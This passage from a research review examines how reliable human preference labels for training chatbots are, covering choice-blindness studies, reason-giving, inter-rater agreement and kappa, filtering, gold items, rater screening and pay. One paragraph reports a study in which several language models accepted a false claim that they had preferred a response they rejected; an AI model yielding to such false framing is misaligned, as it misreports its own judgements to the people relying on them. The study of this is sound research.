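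People who rate chatbots seem to show the same pattern. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, analysed PRISM, a public dataset in which 1,396 people rated 29,347 responses from 21 language models. After each conversation, participants scored their preferred response on qualities such as factuality, then scored how much each quality mattered to their choice. The importance they gave a quality was associated with how highly they had scored the response on it, with a standardised association of 0.55. After controlling for those scores, the association between importance and the text feature meant to capture the same quality was only 0.01.

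Participants also perceived longer responses as more factual. Someone who says she chose a response for its facts may therefore be reporting her impression honestly, even though length helped create it. The contrast between 0.55 and 0.01 is probably exaggerated, because participants scored their perceptions and reasons in the same sitting and in nearly the same words. The text features were also crude. The factuality feature counted numbers and capitalised words, which a false answer can contain as easily as a true one.

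*Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) reports the most direct test on the kind of task that raters do. Fifty people, recruited through the research platform Prolific, each compared 20 pairs of short chatbot responses and chose the better one in each pair. After ten of these choices, a new page showed one response, under a heading stating that the participant had selected it, and asked for a justification. In four of those ten cases, the page showed the response that the participant had rejected. The response had no A or B label, and the other response was no longer visible.

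Participants objected in only 18 of the 200 swapped cases (9%), and 39 of the 50 participants missed all four swaps. One participant was asked why Lucifer is called the morning star and chose a response about the planet Venus. The swapped response claimed that Lucifer is itself a planet, and the participant defended it as "specific and accurate".

Only some participants would justify anything, though that example makes it seem as if people generally would. Wu sorted the 200 justifications by content.

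| What the justification drew on | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Objected that this was not their choice | 18 | 9% |
| The response they had originally chosen | 69 | 34.5% |
| The rejected response now on the page | 42 | 21% |
| Neither, only general praise | 71 | 35.5% |

When participants didn't object to the swap, 111 of their justifications referred to something specific in one of the responses, and 69 of those matched the original choice. These people apparently remembered something about why they had chosen, although they failed to notice the swap. A careful reviewer could have caught these cases because the reasons described content that was not on the page. The reviewer would have had nothing to check in the 71 general comments, such as "Good response. I like it", and would have found nothing wrong with most of the 42 justifications that fitted the rejected response.

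A rationale given after a choice therefore doesn't show that the choice was right, because people can write a fluent and specific rationale for an answer they rejected. But their doing so isn't evidence that the original choice was wrong. Participants may have chosen well and then trusted a page that showed the wrong response as their choice. Many of the choices may also have been close, since participants agreed with the dataset's existing labels on only 56% of pairs. Someone who barely prefers one response can sincerely praise the other, and a comment that the rejected response has a clear list of steps may be true.

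The design also made swaps easy to miss. As Wu acknowledges, professional rating tools often keep both responses on the screen. Some participants may have noticed a swap without saying so, since 40% showed some sign of awareness, many of them only in a questionnaire at the end. Language models first sorted the justifications, although Wu describes a manual check of the results. Wu also deliberately swapped labels in reward-model training data, but those experiments measure the damage from wrong labels, not whether people can explain their choices.

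A recorded reason can still be useful later. Wu ran a similar test on 15 language models, calmly telling each that it had preferred the response it had rejected. When a model's earlier reasoning was in the conversation, most models corrected the mistake almost every time. When the conversation contained only the model's choice, four of the 15 accepted the false claim significantly more often, with DeepSeek-R1 going from 1.5% of the time to 52%. Wu thinks that some models were only matching text, without insight into their preferences. Even so, they could compare the false claim with the written reason.

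### Thinking of reasons before choosing

If rationales written afterwards are unreliable guides to a choice, a developer might ask raters to think of their reasons first. The best-known evidence against doing so is Wilson and Schooler's (1991) *Thinking too much*, in which 49 students tasted and rated five strawberry jams that trained experts had already rated. Before giving their ratings, about half the students wrote down why they liked or disliked each jam, and the others wrote about their choice of university major. The correlation between the students' ratings and the experts' rankings was 0.55 for those who hadn't analysed the jams and 0.11, close to no relationship, for those who had.

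In a second study, 243 students chose between university courses. Some analysed their reasons, and others evaluated every attribute of every course. Both groups' choices matched expert opinion less well than a control group's did. Wilson and Schooler suggested that analysing reasons can draw attention to the wrong criteria, while evaluating many attributes can make all the options look about equally good. Long rubrics may have this second effect on raters, who would then distinguish less sharply between good and bad answers.

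The psychologists Ben Newell and David Shanks think the jam study has more influence than it deserves. In *What the Science Actually Says About Unconscious Decision Making*, an excerpt from their book *Open Minded* published in The MIT Press Reader, they point out that the students' ratings closely matched their own written reasons, perhaps because the students expected someone to check. But this consistency is compatible with Wilson and Schooler's explanation that people follow their stated reasons and so abandon a better judgement.

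Newell and Shanks's other criticism is stronger. Most of the students tasted all five jams before explaining any of them, so their memories of the flavours may have faded or blurred together. Five students in an early version of the experiment wrote their reasons straight after each jam, and they agreed with the experts more closely. Five people are too few to settle the matter, but the result suggests that the delay could have reduced the other students' agreement with the experts. A rater who can reread both answers while writing reasons relies less on memory.

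The MIT Press excerpt doesn't report any direct replication of the jam study, but it does describe attempts to replicate a bolder claim by the Dutch psychologist Ap Dijksterhuis, that people make better complex decisions after a distraction than after conscious thought. In an early experiment, 60% of distracted participants chose the best of four cars, compared with 25% of those who had deliberated. Many researchers, including Newell and Shanks, then failed to reproduce the effect, and a study of almost 400 people found no advantage for distraction in any condition tested. These failures are a good reason for caution about small experiments in the same tradition, though they don't refute the jam study, which was about analysing reasons.

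Wilson's group tested the idea again with a different measure of a good choice. They conceded that someone who prefers a jam the experts dislike has not made a mistake, so *Introspecting About Reasons Can Reduce Post-Choice Satisfaction* (Wilson, Lisle and colleagues, 1993) measured whether people were happy with what they had chosen. Forty-three students, all women, rated five posters and took one home. Two posters showed paintings by Monet and Van Gogh, and three were humorous. Of the 21 students who hadn't analysed their reasons, 20 chose a painting, compared with 14 of the 22 who had. When the researchers telephoned about three weeks later, the students who had analysed their reasons were less satisfied with their posters.

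The explanation was that people focus on whatever is easy to put into words. Someone who loves a Monet may be able to say only that the colours are a little dull and the subject is a haystack, and then persuade herself that she doesn't like it much. After a few weeks her original response returns. This is a serious concern for a rater judging style, because it is easier to write "uses headings" than to explain why a paragraph reads well.

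Nordgren and Dijksterhuis (2009), in *The Devil Is in the Deliberation*, found that giving reasons made people's ratings less consistent. They asked some students to think of clear reasons before rating each item and others to go with their first impression. Everyone rated the same items again less than an hour later. When 32 students rated Chinese characters, the ratings moved by an average of 7.9 points on a 50-point scale for those who had looked for reasons and 5.8 for those who hadn't. The differences for paintings and jellybeans were in the same direction.

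The experiment with paintings also tested accuracy, by mixing works from the Museum of Modern Art in New York with works from the Museum of Bad Art in Boston. Students who looked for reasons were no better at telling them apart than students who followed their first impression, and not significantly worse. The samples were small, and the first two results only just reached statistical significance. After the failure of Dijksterhuis's claims about distraction, the results need independent replication before a developer relies on them.

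All these experiments concern taste or appearance, and most of the participants had no special training. Wilson and colleagues cite an earlier study in which analysing reasons changed the political attitudes of people who knew little about politics but not those of people who knew a lot. Similarly, an editor asked why a paragraph works may give reasons that match her first response, while a novice may give reasons that only sound plausible.

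The results also shouldn't extend to questions that a rater can work out. In the bat-and-ball puzzle, the two items cost $1.10 together and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Anyone who has to justify the tempting answer of 10 cents for the ball by adding up the prices will find that the bat then costs $1.10 and the total is $1.20. Giving a reason helps here because the rater can test it while giving it, which arithmetic doesn't allow for a judgement about a poster or a jam.

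### Reflection with help

Merely listing reasons is a limited form of reflection, because nobody questions them. Blair, Larson and Law (2025), in *Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment*, tried a method closer to Rawls's idea of moving back and forth between cases and principles. Twenty-one participants watched simulated agents gather apples from one another's orchards and decided whether one agent was behaving respectfully. Each participant commented on a few examples. A language model then guessed which features the participant was relying on, suggested others and asked whether they mattered. After this conversation, which took about 16 minutes on average, each participant labelled 50 new scenarios.

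The reflection led seven of the 21 participants to revise their view enough to go through the first stage again. In interviews, several described starting with a simple idea, such as staying in one's own orchard, and arriving at a more complicated one. A language model given the whole conversation then predicted participants' labels with 68% balanced accuracy, a measure on which guessing scores 50%. A version based on participants' examples and explanations, without the reflective conversation, reached 59%. In a second study, in which nine people judged dilemmas involving self-driving cars, the figures were 65% and 53%.

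Participants explained their verdicts in both versions, so the improvement came from the questioning and not simply from having reasons. But the study doesn't show that reflection made the labels better, because every participant reflected before labelling and there are no unreflective labels to compare. The language model's suggestions also shaped some participants' definitions of respect, so those participants may have moved towards ideas that were easy for the model to apply. For the self-driving cars, a small neural network trained on 30 bare labels from each person correctly predicted that person's other labels 79% of the time, compared with 65% for predictions based on the reflective conversations. The conversations used only about six examples per person, so reflection may be most useful when labels are scarce.

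Raters can also be given reasons instead of writing their own. In *Closing the Loop*, Bertaglia, Huber and colleagues (2023) asked 11 volunteers to decide whether 200 Instagram posts were advertisements. Some saw only the caption, while others also saw a short explanation by ChatGPT that pointed out evidence such as a brand's name or a discount code. All the raters in the group without explanations agreed on about 93 of the 200 posts, compared with about 109 in the group with explanations.

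The researchers warned that raters could be consistently applying the same wrong judgement. Their one partial check on accuracy used posts that openly carried a tag such as "#ad". Raters identified 91% of these without explanations and 94% with them, which looks like a difference of one post out of about thirty. Four people labelled the posts both ways. Their majority verdict matched ChatGPT's prediction on 78.5% of posts without explanations and 87% with them, although they called almost the same share of posts advertisements each time. The explanations therefore seem to have changed which posts they labelled as advertisements, and moved their labels closer to ChatGPT's predictions.

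If the model is usually right, adding its explanations is an improvement. But a developer who adds them to increase agreement among raters may be paying several people to endorse one model's opinion.

### Stated priorities and rewarded features

Rubrics and instructions depend on someone stating what makes an answer good, so it matters whether such statements match what people reward. In the PRISM data, participants scored the importance of several qualities, including factuality, safety and creativity, before they talked to any model. Chen and colleagues used these scores to test whether people who gave a quality higher priority also gave higher ratings to responses that had more of it.

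Whether people's stated priorities predicted their ratings depended on how the quality was measured. When it was measured by features of the text, such as the number of cautionary phrases for safety, stated priorities had an average effect of only 0.09 points on a 100-point scale, with a standard error of 0.08. When it was measured by other participants' opinions of the model that wrote the response, the effect was about 0.9 points and clearly different from zero. People who cared more about creativity, for example, gave somewhat higher ratings to models that others found creative. Stated priorities were therefore related to ratings, but through impressions of the models rather than features that are easy to count in the text.

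Length had the strongest influence on ratings, but the survey did not include it among the priorities participants could choose. For the same prompt, a response one standard deviation longer received 5.6 more points. Some participants asked for shorter or longer answers in their written comments, and these requests matched their behaviour. People who had asked for shorter answers in earlier conversations gave length less weight in later ones.

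A developer's rubric should therefore name things that a rater can point to. With a criterion like "informative", raters can reward length without noticing, because longer answers seem more informative. A criterion like "answers in under 150 words unless the user asks for detail" prevents this. But even concrete comments help little in predicting an individual's choices. Adding them to a model that already predicted 65.8% of choices correctly improved its accuracy by 0.13 percentage points, and adding the stated priorities brought no detectable improvement. The participants were crowdworkers rating models from late 2023, with about six conversations each, so personal statements might be more useful with longer histories.

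### Marking the text while judging

A rater who marks the words she objects to as she reads doesn't have to reconstruct her reasons later or come up with them in advance. CH-Wang and colleagues developed a method for this. Three annotators first explained in their own words what they liked and disliked in 100 responses. The researchers turned these comments into a list of 20 reasons for liking a passage and 19 for disliking one. Four new annotators then highlighted passages in pairs of responses, ticked the reasons that applied, chose the better response and briefly explained their choice.

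The full procedure took an average of 455 seconds per pair, 9% more than the 419 seconds for a choice alone. Annotators marked about ten passages per pair and ticked nearly four reasons for each, so the 36 extra seconds come to less than one second per tick. Most of the marking must have replaced something that raters otherwise do silently, such as rereading or weighing up the answers. Giving reasons might add a much larger percentage to the time for a comparison that takes ten seconds.

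The marks were useful in training. The researchers had a language model rewrite each response to fix the passages that annotators disliked, one at a time, and then trained the model to prefer each version to the one before. Human judges gave the resulting model an Elo score of 1634, against 1465 for a model trained on the annotators' ordinary choices, which corresponds to winning about 73% of direct comparisons. The interval for the difference was wide, from 4 to 247 points. The improvement also doesn't show that marking made annotators choose better, because the improved model never trained on their choices. The reasons were useful as instructions for rewriting, and they can be useful in that way even if they weren't the true causes of anyone's preference. For example, a rater can be right that a sentence is misleading even if that isn't why she disliked the answer.

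Four annotators judged the same 100 pairs. Their agreement on the better response was moderate, with a kappa of 0.47, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Their agreement on the exact passages and reasons was negligible. The researchers point out that nobody had to mark every fault, so an annotator might accept a colleague's mark that she hadn't made herself.

People who choose the same label can still have different reasons for it. In *Being Right for Whose Right Reasons?*, Thorn Jakobsen, Cabello and Søgaard (2023) recruited raters from six groups, defined by age and ethnicity, to label short texts and highlight the words that supported their labels. On a common-sense question about where people would stand in a line outside, for example, two raters could both answer "bus depot" while one highlights "people standing" and the other "a line outside". The researchers compared highlights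 only where all six groups had chosen the same label. That was 161 of the 500 common-sense questions and roughly half the texts in two tasks about positive and negative reviews. The highlights still differed, and in the review tasks those of younger Black raters overlapped least with everyone else's. Each group supplied only one rater per item, so some of the disagreement is ordinary variation between individuals.

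A developer who checks rationales against an expected one would therefore throw out correct labels, and more from some groups than from others. It is fairer and more informative to ask whether a rater's reason is true of the answer and relevant to the question, even if no other rater gave it.

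## What a rater study must report, and what agreement proves

Most labels come without reasons, and reading the reasons raters do give is slow, so developers usually check labels in bulk, by testing the raters or comparing their labels with somebody else's. Each common check catches a particular kind of bad labelling, but most can miss a mistake that all the raters make.

| Check | What a good result shows | What it can't rule out |
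|---|---|---|
| Agreement between raters | They aren't choosing at random | They share a mistake |
| Agreement with the designers | They can predict the designers' choices | The designers are wrong |
| Gold items | They get items with known answers right | They do worse on harder items, or the answer key is wrong |
| Attention checks | They were reading the text | They read it and judge badly |
| Repeated items | They judge by something steady | That something is irrelevant, such as length |
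| Randomised order | Position doesn't favour one model overall | Position still sways individual labels |
| Blinding (hiding which model wrote an answer) | The model's name didn't sway them | They respond to its familiar style |

Randomising the order matters because a preference for one position can look like a difference in quality. Suppose two answers are equally good and raters pick the one on the left 60% of the time. If model X's answer always appears on the left, the best-fitting reward gap in its favour is the logarithm of 60/40, or about 0.41. With a random order, the gap averages to zero.

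Researchers can also test for position bias afterwards. In *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning* (Dsouza and Kovatchev, 2025), raters preferred the first answer in 43% of cases and the second in 37%, with no preference in the rest. The same raters had also scored each answer on its own, and the answers shown first in the pairs had slightly higher scores. The researchers concluded that the difference came from quality, not position.

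### How much agreement is luck

Two raters who toss coins agree half the time. Cohen's kappa, the usual correction for this, measures how far agreement exceeds chance, as a share of the most it could exceed it by:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 0 means that raters agree no more often than expected by chance, and 1 means that they always agree. When raters choose between two answers and pick each position about half the time, chance agreement is about 0.5. Raw agreement of 63% then gives a kappa of (0.63 − 0.5) / 0.5 = 0.26. Raising raw agreement by 13 points, to 76%, doubles kappa to 0.52.

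Chance agreement is higher if raters favour one position. Two raters who can't tell the answers apart, but who each choose the left-hand one 80% of the time, agree on 0.8² + 0.2² = 68% of pairs. Their kappa is correctly 0, because all of this agreement is due to chance.

Suppose both raters always pick the longer answer, which is on the left half the time. They agree on every pair and their kappa is 1, although neither has considered quality. Kappa corrects for how often raters pick each side, but not for a bad reason they share.

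### From agreement to accuracy

Suppose one answer in every pair is better, and two raters each pick it 75% of the time. If their errors are independent, they are both right on 0.75² = 56.25% of pairs and both wrong on 0.25² = 6.25%, so they agree on 62.5%. Two raters who are each right only 25% of the time would agree just as often, so even under these assumptions, inferring accuracy from agreement requires outside evidence that the raters do better than chance.

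If the raters' errors may be related, we can infer much less about their accuracy from how often they agree. On the 37% of pairs where they disagree, one is right and the other wrong, which adds 18.5 points to their average accuracy. On the other 63%, they are both right or both wrong, and we can't tell which from the agreement rate. Their average accuracy could be anywhere from 18.5%, if they are always wrong when they agree, to 81.5%, if they are always right when they agree.

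| Raw agreement | Kappa, for a balanced two-way choice | Accuracy if errors are independent | Possible average accuracy if errors are related |
|---|---|---|---|
| 63% | 0.26 | 75% | 18.5% to 81.5% |
| 76% | 0.52 | 86% | 12% to 88% |
| 100% | 1 | 100% | 0% to 100% |

Higher agreement between raters raises the accuracy estimate that assumes their errors are independent, but it also widens the range of possible accuracies. To narrow that range, a developer needs correct answers to some items from a source other than the raters.

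### Who agreed with whom in 2022

Ouyang and colleagues reported in 2022 that the raters who produced their training data agreed with one another 72.6% of the time. A second group, hired from the same vendors without a screening test, agreed 77.3% of the time. The paper compares these figures with earlier work on summaries, in which researchers agreed 73% of the time.

The unscreened raters agreed more than the screened ones, so high agreement doesn't necessarily indicate skill. Perhaps untrained people respond more uniformly to obvious features such as length, or perhaps the unscreened raters had easier items, but the agreement figures can't show which.

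Bai and colleagues compared their crowdworkers with Anthropic's researchers and found average agreement of about 63%, which they called poor. The comparison used about 320 examples, so the margin of sampling error is about five points either way. They suspected that the sample was unusually hard, because their reward model did several points worse on it than on the full test set.

If the researchers' opinion is the standard, as in Coyne's extension model, the 63% agreement is the crowdworkers' accuracy. If the standard is the truth, the accuracy that 63% implies depends on how often the researchers were right. For example, if the researchers were right 90% of the time and their errors were independent of the crowdworkers', the crowdworkers were right about 66% of the time, because 0.9 × 0.66 + 0.1 × 0.34 is about 0.63.

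The largest reward model agreed with the researchers slightly more often than the crowdworkers did, even though it was trained on crowdworkers' choices. One would expect this if many of the crowdworkers' errors were random, since a model can average those out.

Later papers sometimes confuse these figures. Lodoen and Orchard (2025), in *Ethics and Persuasion in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, state that OpenAI selected annotators who agreed with each other at a high rate, 76%, and that agreement among Anthropic's annotators was 63%. In fact, OpenAI's screening measured agreement with its researchers, and the raters' agreement with one another was 72.6% or 77.3%. Anthropic's 63% was the agreement between crowdworkers and researchers. The 76% and 63% figures measure different things, so comparing them doesn't show that OpenAI's raters were better.

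### Agreement after filtering

Some recent datasets report far higher agreement. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) released more than 40,000 comparisons with a kappa of 0.89. Three to five raters scored each pair from −3 (the first answer is much better) to 3 (the second is much better). The kappa was weighted to penalise large disagreements much more than small ones. Two raters who each slightly prefer a different answer therefore count as fairly close, although their choices would be opposites as binary labels.

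They also filtered the labels before calculating kappa. For each pair, they kept the three scores that agreed most, and dropped the pair if even those three were more than two points apart. They credit the high kappa partly to this filtering and partly to careful recruitment.

Filtering of this kind can produce agreement even when raters choose at random. If five people each toss a coin, at least three coins always land the same way, so keeping the three that agree most always gives perfect agreement. The HelpSteer3 raters weren't choosing at random, and some of the scores the researchers removed were probably careless. But the 0.89 describes only the labels the researchers kept, so it can't show how often two of the raters would have agreed on a new pair of responses.

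Dsouza and Kovatchev's figures from before and after filtering show how much it can raise agreement. They asked 33 graduate students to judge 720 pairs from the Anthropic dataset, with two students judging each pair. The students chose the same option 59% of the time, with a kappa of 0.40. (This kappa is higher than the 0.26 for Anthropic's 63% partly because the students could also choose "neither", which makes chance agreement less likely.) After the researchers removed the pairs with the sharpest disagreements, about 13% of the total, kappa rose to 0.64, although the students' judgements had not changed.

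Removing those pairs would be reasonable if they were inherently ambiguous, but the same students mostly disagreed about different items when they scored the answers one at a time. The overlap between the two sets of sharp disagreements was only 0.25, where 1 is complete overlap. Much of the apparent ambiguity in the items therefore came from the question format or the rater's state at the time.

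Filtering by agreement doesn't reliably improve training. In *Can You Rely on Synthetic Labellers in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning?*, Metcalf, Sarabia and colleagues (2024) collected 50 verdicts on each pair of clips of a simulated walking figure. Training only on pairs with high agreement did not meaningfully change how well the figure learned to stand, walk or run. These were simple physical tasks, and the result might differ for chatbots. When the labels are evidence of a community's views, filtering also removes some of those views.

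### Gold items and attention checks

Gold items compare raters with a fixed answer instead of with one another. Items with certain answers are hard to find when most comparisons are a matter of degree. *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (Liu, Cai and colleagues, 2025) uses a reward model to choose them. On most of the six datasets examined, the reward model matched the recorded label more than 90% of the time on the tenth of pairs where its confidence was highest.

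They then tested such items on 90 people recruited through Prolific. Each person made nine judgements about which of two responses was safer, and two of the nine were checks. Half the participants got gold items that looked like all the others. The other half got attention checks, which were the same two items with an added instruction to select a particular response. Anyone who passed both checks earned a bonus worth half the basic payment.

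| Type of check | Accuracy on the other seven items, passed both checks | Accuracy on the other seven items, failed at least one |
|---|---|---|
| Gold items | 92.2% | 81.1% |
| Attention checks | 90.3% | 83.3% |

Gold items separated the better raters from the worse ones more clearly, but the gap was 11 points, which is less than one item in seven. Some careful people may also have failed the attention checks. One check required participants to select a response that explained how to humiliate a former partner online, although the task was to choose the safer response. A participant who kept to the task would have failed the check.

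"Accuracy" here means matching the dataset's existing labels on pairs where a reward model gave those labels at least 90% probability. The experiment therefore shows that people who agree with a reward model on two items tend to agree with it on seven more. This helps catch people who click at random, but not raters who share the reward model's mistakes, so a developer who selects raters this way will tend to keep those mistakes. It is safer for experts to work out the answers to gold items without seeing the reward model's scores.

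### Audits and bonuses

A developer can ask an expert to relabel some of a rater's work instead of planting gold items. In *How Humans Help LLMs*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) calculated how much relabelling an expert would need to do to detect a hypothetical rater who gives full attention to a certain share of pairs and guesses on the rest.

Identifying an inattentive rater by comparing their labels with an expert's can take a long time, because attentive people disagree too. Suppose that 70% of attentive people, experts included, would prefer answer A in a typical pair. An attentive rater then agrees with an expert 0.7² + 0.3² = 58% of the time, while a rater who guesses on half the pairs agrees 54% of the time. A few dozen items are too few to tell these rates apart. The researchers found that even an ideal test would need between 100 and 500 items per rater to keep errors reasonably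 low on three of the four datasets they studied. They point out that a company that could afford that much expert checking could hire the experts to do the labelling.

One recommended check is to give some items to the same rater twice. An attentive rater should usually repeat a choice, while one who guesses will repeat it only half the time, so this check needs fewer items and no expert. It assumes that attentive people rarely change their minds, which only experiments with repeated items can establish. It also can't detect a rater who always picks the longer answer, since that rater would repeat every choice.

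How a developer uses the results affects how raters behave. With a bonus for passing a threshold, a rater who expects to pass easily gains nothing from more care and can ease off until they only just pass. Liu, Wang and colleagues compared this with pay that rises steadily with measured quality. In their model, the developer's loss from imperfect monitoring shrinks in proportion to 1/n under rising pay, where n is the number of items checked, but only in proportion to 1/√(n log n) under the bonus. Going from 100 checked items to 400 would cut the loss to a quarter under rising pay and to about 44% under the bonus. The model assumes that raters weigh pay against effort, but real raters may also care about doing the job properly.

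Both schemes pay raters for whatever the check measures. If the check is agreement with an expert, a rater who disagrees for a good reason earns more by keeping quiet.

### Screening and pay

Developers also shape their labels by choosing the raters. Ouyang and colleagues favoured applicants who agreed with them. They also scored the answers applicants wrote to sensitive prompts out of seven, with a soft cutoff at six.

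Screening raters by their agreement with an answer key can reject the more accurate rater. Suppose the researchers write the key themselves and one item in five contains a cue that fools them. Two people apply to be raters, and each must agree with the key on at least 75% of items to pass.

- The cue doesn't affect Ana, who is right on 90% of items of every kind. She matches the key on 90% of the ordinary items but only 10% of the misleading ones, which comes to 74%, and she fails.
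- Ben is right on 85% of the ordinary items, and the cue fools him every time. He matches the key on 85% of the ordinary items and all the misleading ones, which comes to 88%, and he passes.

Ana is right 90% of the time and Ben 68% of the time. Ben is the better hire only if the job is to reproduce the researchers' opinions. If the job is to say which answer is better, hiring for agreement with the researchers replaces an independent judgement with a copy of their own. Later agreement between the researchers and their raters would then be no evidence that either group was right, because the researchers chose raters who agreed with them.

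Studies can screen raters without using anyone's verdicts. For HelpSteer3, the vendors recruited more than 6,400 people from 77 countries and regions, and required a relevant degree for science questions, software work experience for code, and fluency for other languages. Screening by qualifications doesn't guarantee good judgement, but it leaves raters free to disagree with the researchers. Bai and colleagues chose crowdworkers partly for the quality of their writing and never filtered them by agreement, which kept their judgement independent but may help to explain the low agreement of 63%.

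Raters' pay varies widely between studies. For *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025), a vendor paid 3,603 people in five countries between $28 and $90 an hour, depending on their education and country, to give their own opinions rather than judge against a rubric. For *Robust Preference Alignment via Directional Neighborhood Consensus* (2025), workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, earned one cent each time they compared two answers, weighing helpfulness against length. To earn $7.25 an hour, the US federal minimum wage, a worker would have to finish a comparison every five seconds. The researchers admitted only workers with an approval rate of at least 95%, which shows that earlier clients had accepted their work, not that their judgements were accurate.

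Paying raters per item rewards speed, whatever the amount. Bai and colleagues found it easier to encourage very good work on Upwork, where they could pay by the hour, but Mechanical Turk workers were much faster and produced about 80% of the data.

### How much studies report

Researchers who study human evaluation have long complained that papers describe their evaluations in too little detail to repeat. *The Human Evaluation Datasheet 1.0* (Shimorina and Belz, 2021) addresses this with a standard form for recording how an evaluation was done. *Preregistering NLP Research* (2021) lists 20 of the form's questions, including what training evaluators receive, what they see on the screen, how much control they have over their pace and how the researchers process the responses. Researchers can answer most of these before a study starts, which makes it harder to choose a convenient rule for discarding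 responses after seeing the labels.

The problem has continued. *On Challenges in Evaluation Methodology* (2026) cites two 2023 papers by Anya Belz and colleagues on attempts to repeat human evaluations. One has "reproducibility crisis" in its title, and the other's title lists missing information, unresponsive authors and experimental flaws as obstacles.

RLHF papers vary in how well they meet the standards. Ouyang and colleagues are among the more open about who their raters were, though their demographic figures come from the 19 people who answered a voluntary survey. They also published long extracts from their instructions for the final evaluations, but not from those for labelling the training data, which had different priorities and changed during the project.

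Other papers report much less. *Decoding Alignment* (2025) looked for the same details in Google's reports on its early Gemini models. It found a general assurance that data collection followed the company's best practices, but nothing on how Google screened or trained raters, how many preferences it collected or whether it filtered them. *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* (2026) calls its raters' pay "competitive" and "adequate" without giving an amount, and mentions "review and aggregation rules" for settling disagreements without stating them. Lambert's textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), notes that OpenAI publishes a specification of how its models should behave, but that outsiders don't know how this translates into data collection.

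The time raters spend on each comparison is easy to record, and some researchers report it. OpenAI's 2021 paper on WebGPT, a model that looked up answers on the web, reports an average of ten minutes per comparison. It also mentions a 17-page manual and a trial task that staff checked by hand. Public preference datasets usually don't include rating times.

The choice of vendor can affect ratings. In HelpSteer3, raters from one vendor mostly gave firm preferences, while those from another, who handled the non-English items, gave scores clustered around a tie. Wang and colleagues suggest that the first vendor may have trained its raters to be decisive, or that the non-English prompts may have been easier. A reader who did not know the vendors' names and instructions would probably attribute the difference to the answers.

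Before anyone treats a study's labels as evidence of quality, it should report:

- what the labels are evidence of (facts, a community's views or the designers' wishes), and the exact question that raters answered
- how the researchers recruited, screened, trained and paid the raters, and how many labels each rater gave
- the full instructions for these particular labels, and whether raters could look things up or declare a tie
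- the time that raters had and the time they took
- whether the order was random and whether raters knew which model wrote each answer
- agreement before any filtering, with kappa, the number of items and who agreed with whom
- how many labels the researchers removed, and by what rule
- accuracy on a sample of similar items, against answers that don't come from the raters, the reward model or the people who screened the raters.

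## Whether quick judgements are stable, and what speed tells us

Giving raters the same item twice identifies those who guess only if attentive raters rarely change their minds. If attentive raters often do, a label may record a passing reaction instead of a settled view of which answer is better. That would be a problem whether the label stands for a preference or a factual verdict, because a fleeting preference is a poor training target and a rater who reverses a factual verdict must have been wrong at least once.

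### Answers without opinions

The political scientist Philip Converse reported in 1964 that when surveys asked the same people the same political questions at different times, their answers on several issues matched very poorly. Many people seemed to be answering at random. Researchers call such answers non-attitudes. People give them when they have no opinion but want to be cooperative or avoid looking ignorant. Adding an "I don't know" option, which many rating forms lack, can sharply change the pattern of answers.

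In 1995 the psychologist Paul Slovic described a milder problem, constructed preferences. On his account, people often have no ready-made preference and put one together when asked, using whatever considerations come to mind. They may choose A over B and then give B the higher score. A rater might see a cautious answer about a celebrity as fair today and evasive next week. Both reactions respond to something in the answer, so a constructed preference carries some information, unlike a non-attitude.

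Ghafouri and colleagues add two more categories: measurement artefacts, where the rater misread the text or the task, and genuine preferences, which should be stable over time and under rewording, and should predict what people do. They also note that a rater who always takes "helpful" to mean "informative" will pass every consistency check.

### Repeated items in two public datasets

To see how often raters contradict themselves, Ghafouri and colleagues searched the PRISM chatbot ratings for cases where one person had scored similar items at least 15 points apart on a 100-point scale. They found 136 such cases among 683 candidate pairs, or 20%. In an appendix, they report a rate of 55% for a much larger pool at the same similarity threshold.

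Neither percentage measures how often people contradict themselves. Nearly all of the 136 pairs had identical prompts, but only 65 also had identical responses, and a rater who gives 80 to a good answer and 40 to a bad answer to the same question is consistent. Only 44 of those also came from the same model, and the researchers sorted these true repeats by hand.

| Category | Cases | Example, with one person's scores |
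|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | 25 (57%) | A friendly reply to "Hello": 10, 50 and 100 |
| Constructed preference | 14 (32%) | A neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model: 87 and 54 |
| Measurement artefact | 4 (9%) | A reply that only repeated the user's question: 47 and 1 |
| Genuine but unsettled preference | 1 (2%) | A reply agreeing that nobody who leads an insurrection can be a good person: 63 and 85 |

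These cases show that large reversals happen but, as the researchers acknowledge, not how often, because they kept only repeats that differed by 15 points or more. The sorting also depends on their judgement, because they called a case a non-attitude when they could think of no reasonable preference about the content. Predictably, all 18 routine exchanges, such as greetings, ended up in that category. Carelessness would explain the greeting scores just as well as a lack of preference. Noisy labels on greetings would also do a developer little harm. The 14 constructed preferences matter more, because they include the contested topics on which a developer most wants people's opinions.

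The second dataset comes from *PluriHarms* (2026), for which 100 Americans scored how harmful various requests to an AI would be. Nobody scored the same request twice, so Ghafouri and colleagues compared scores for three pairs of requests they judged equivalent in meaning. In 16.7% of the 281 cases where one person had scored both requests in a pair, the scores differed by more than 30 points. One person gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's controls and 0 to a similar request worded differently.

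One researcher decided which pairs were equivalent, and the reactor pair is debatable. One version is about ignoring alarms and the other is about maximising power output, which sounds a little more like bad engineering than sabotage. On average, people scored the first version 15 points higher. On a pair of harmless questions about executives' education, only 5% of people gave scores more than 30 points apart. The pairs are also few and mostly about alarming subjects, and the raters judged requests, not a model's answers. The 16.7% figure is therefore a poor guide to how often raters waver when they compare two recipes.

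### The harm verdicts that flip

Ghafouri and colleagues found that removing inconsistent raters changed the majority's verdict on whether a request was harmful for 18.6% of requests.

1. Three language models sorted the requests into 36 themes, such as privacy and self-harm, and the researchers kept only the labels on which all three agreed.
2. For each rater and each theme with at least five requests, the researchers calculated how widely the rater's scores varied.
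3. They divided this by the variation they would expect in a random set of the same rater's scores. A ratio near 1 means that the theme made no difference to how much the scores varied, and a low ratio means that the scores within a theme were close together.
4. They split the raters at the median ratio and compared the majority verdicts, counting a score above 50 as a verdict of harmful.

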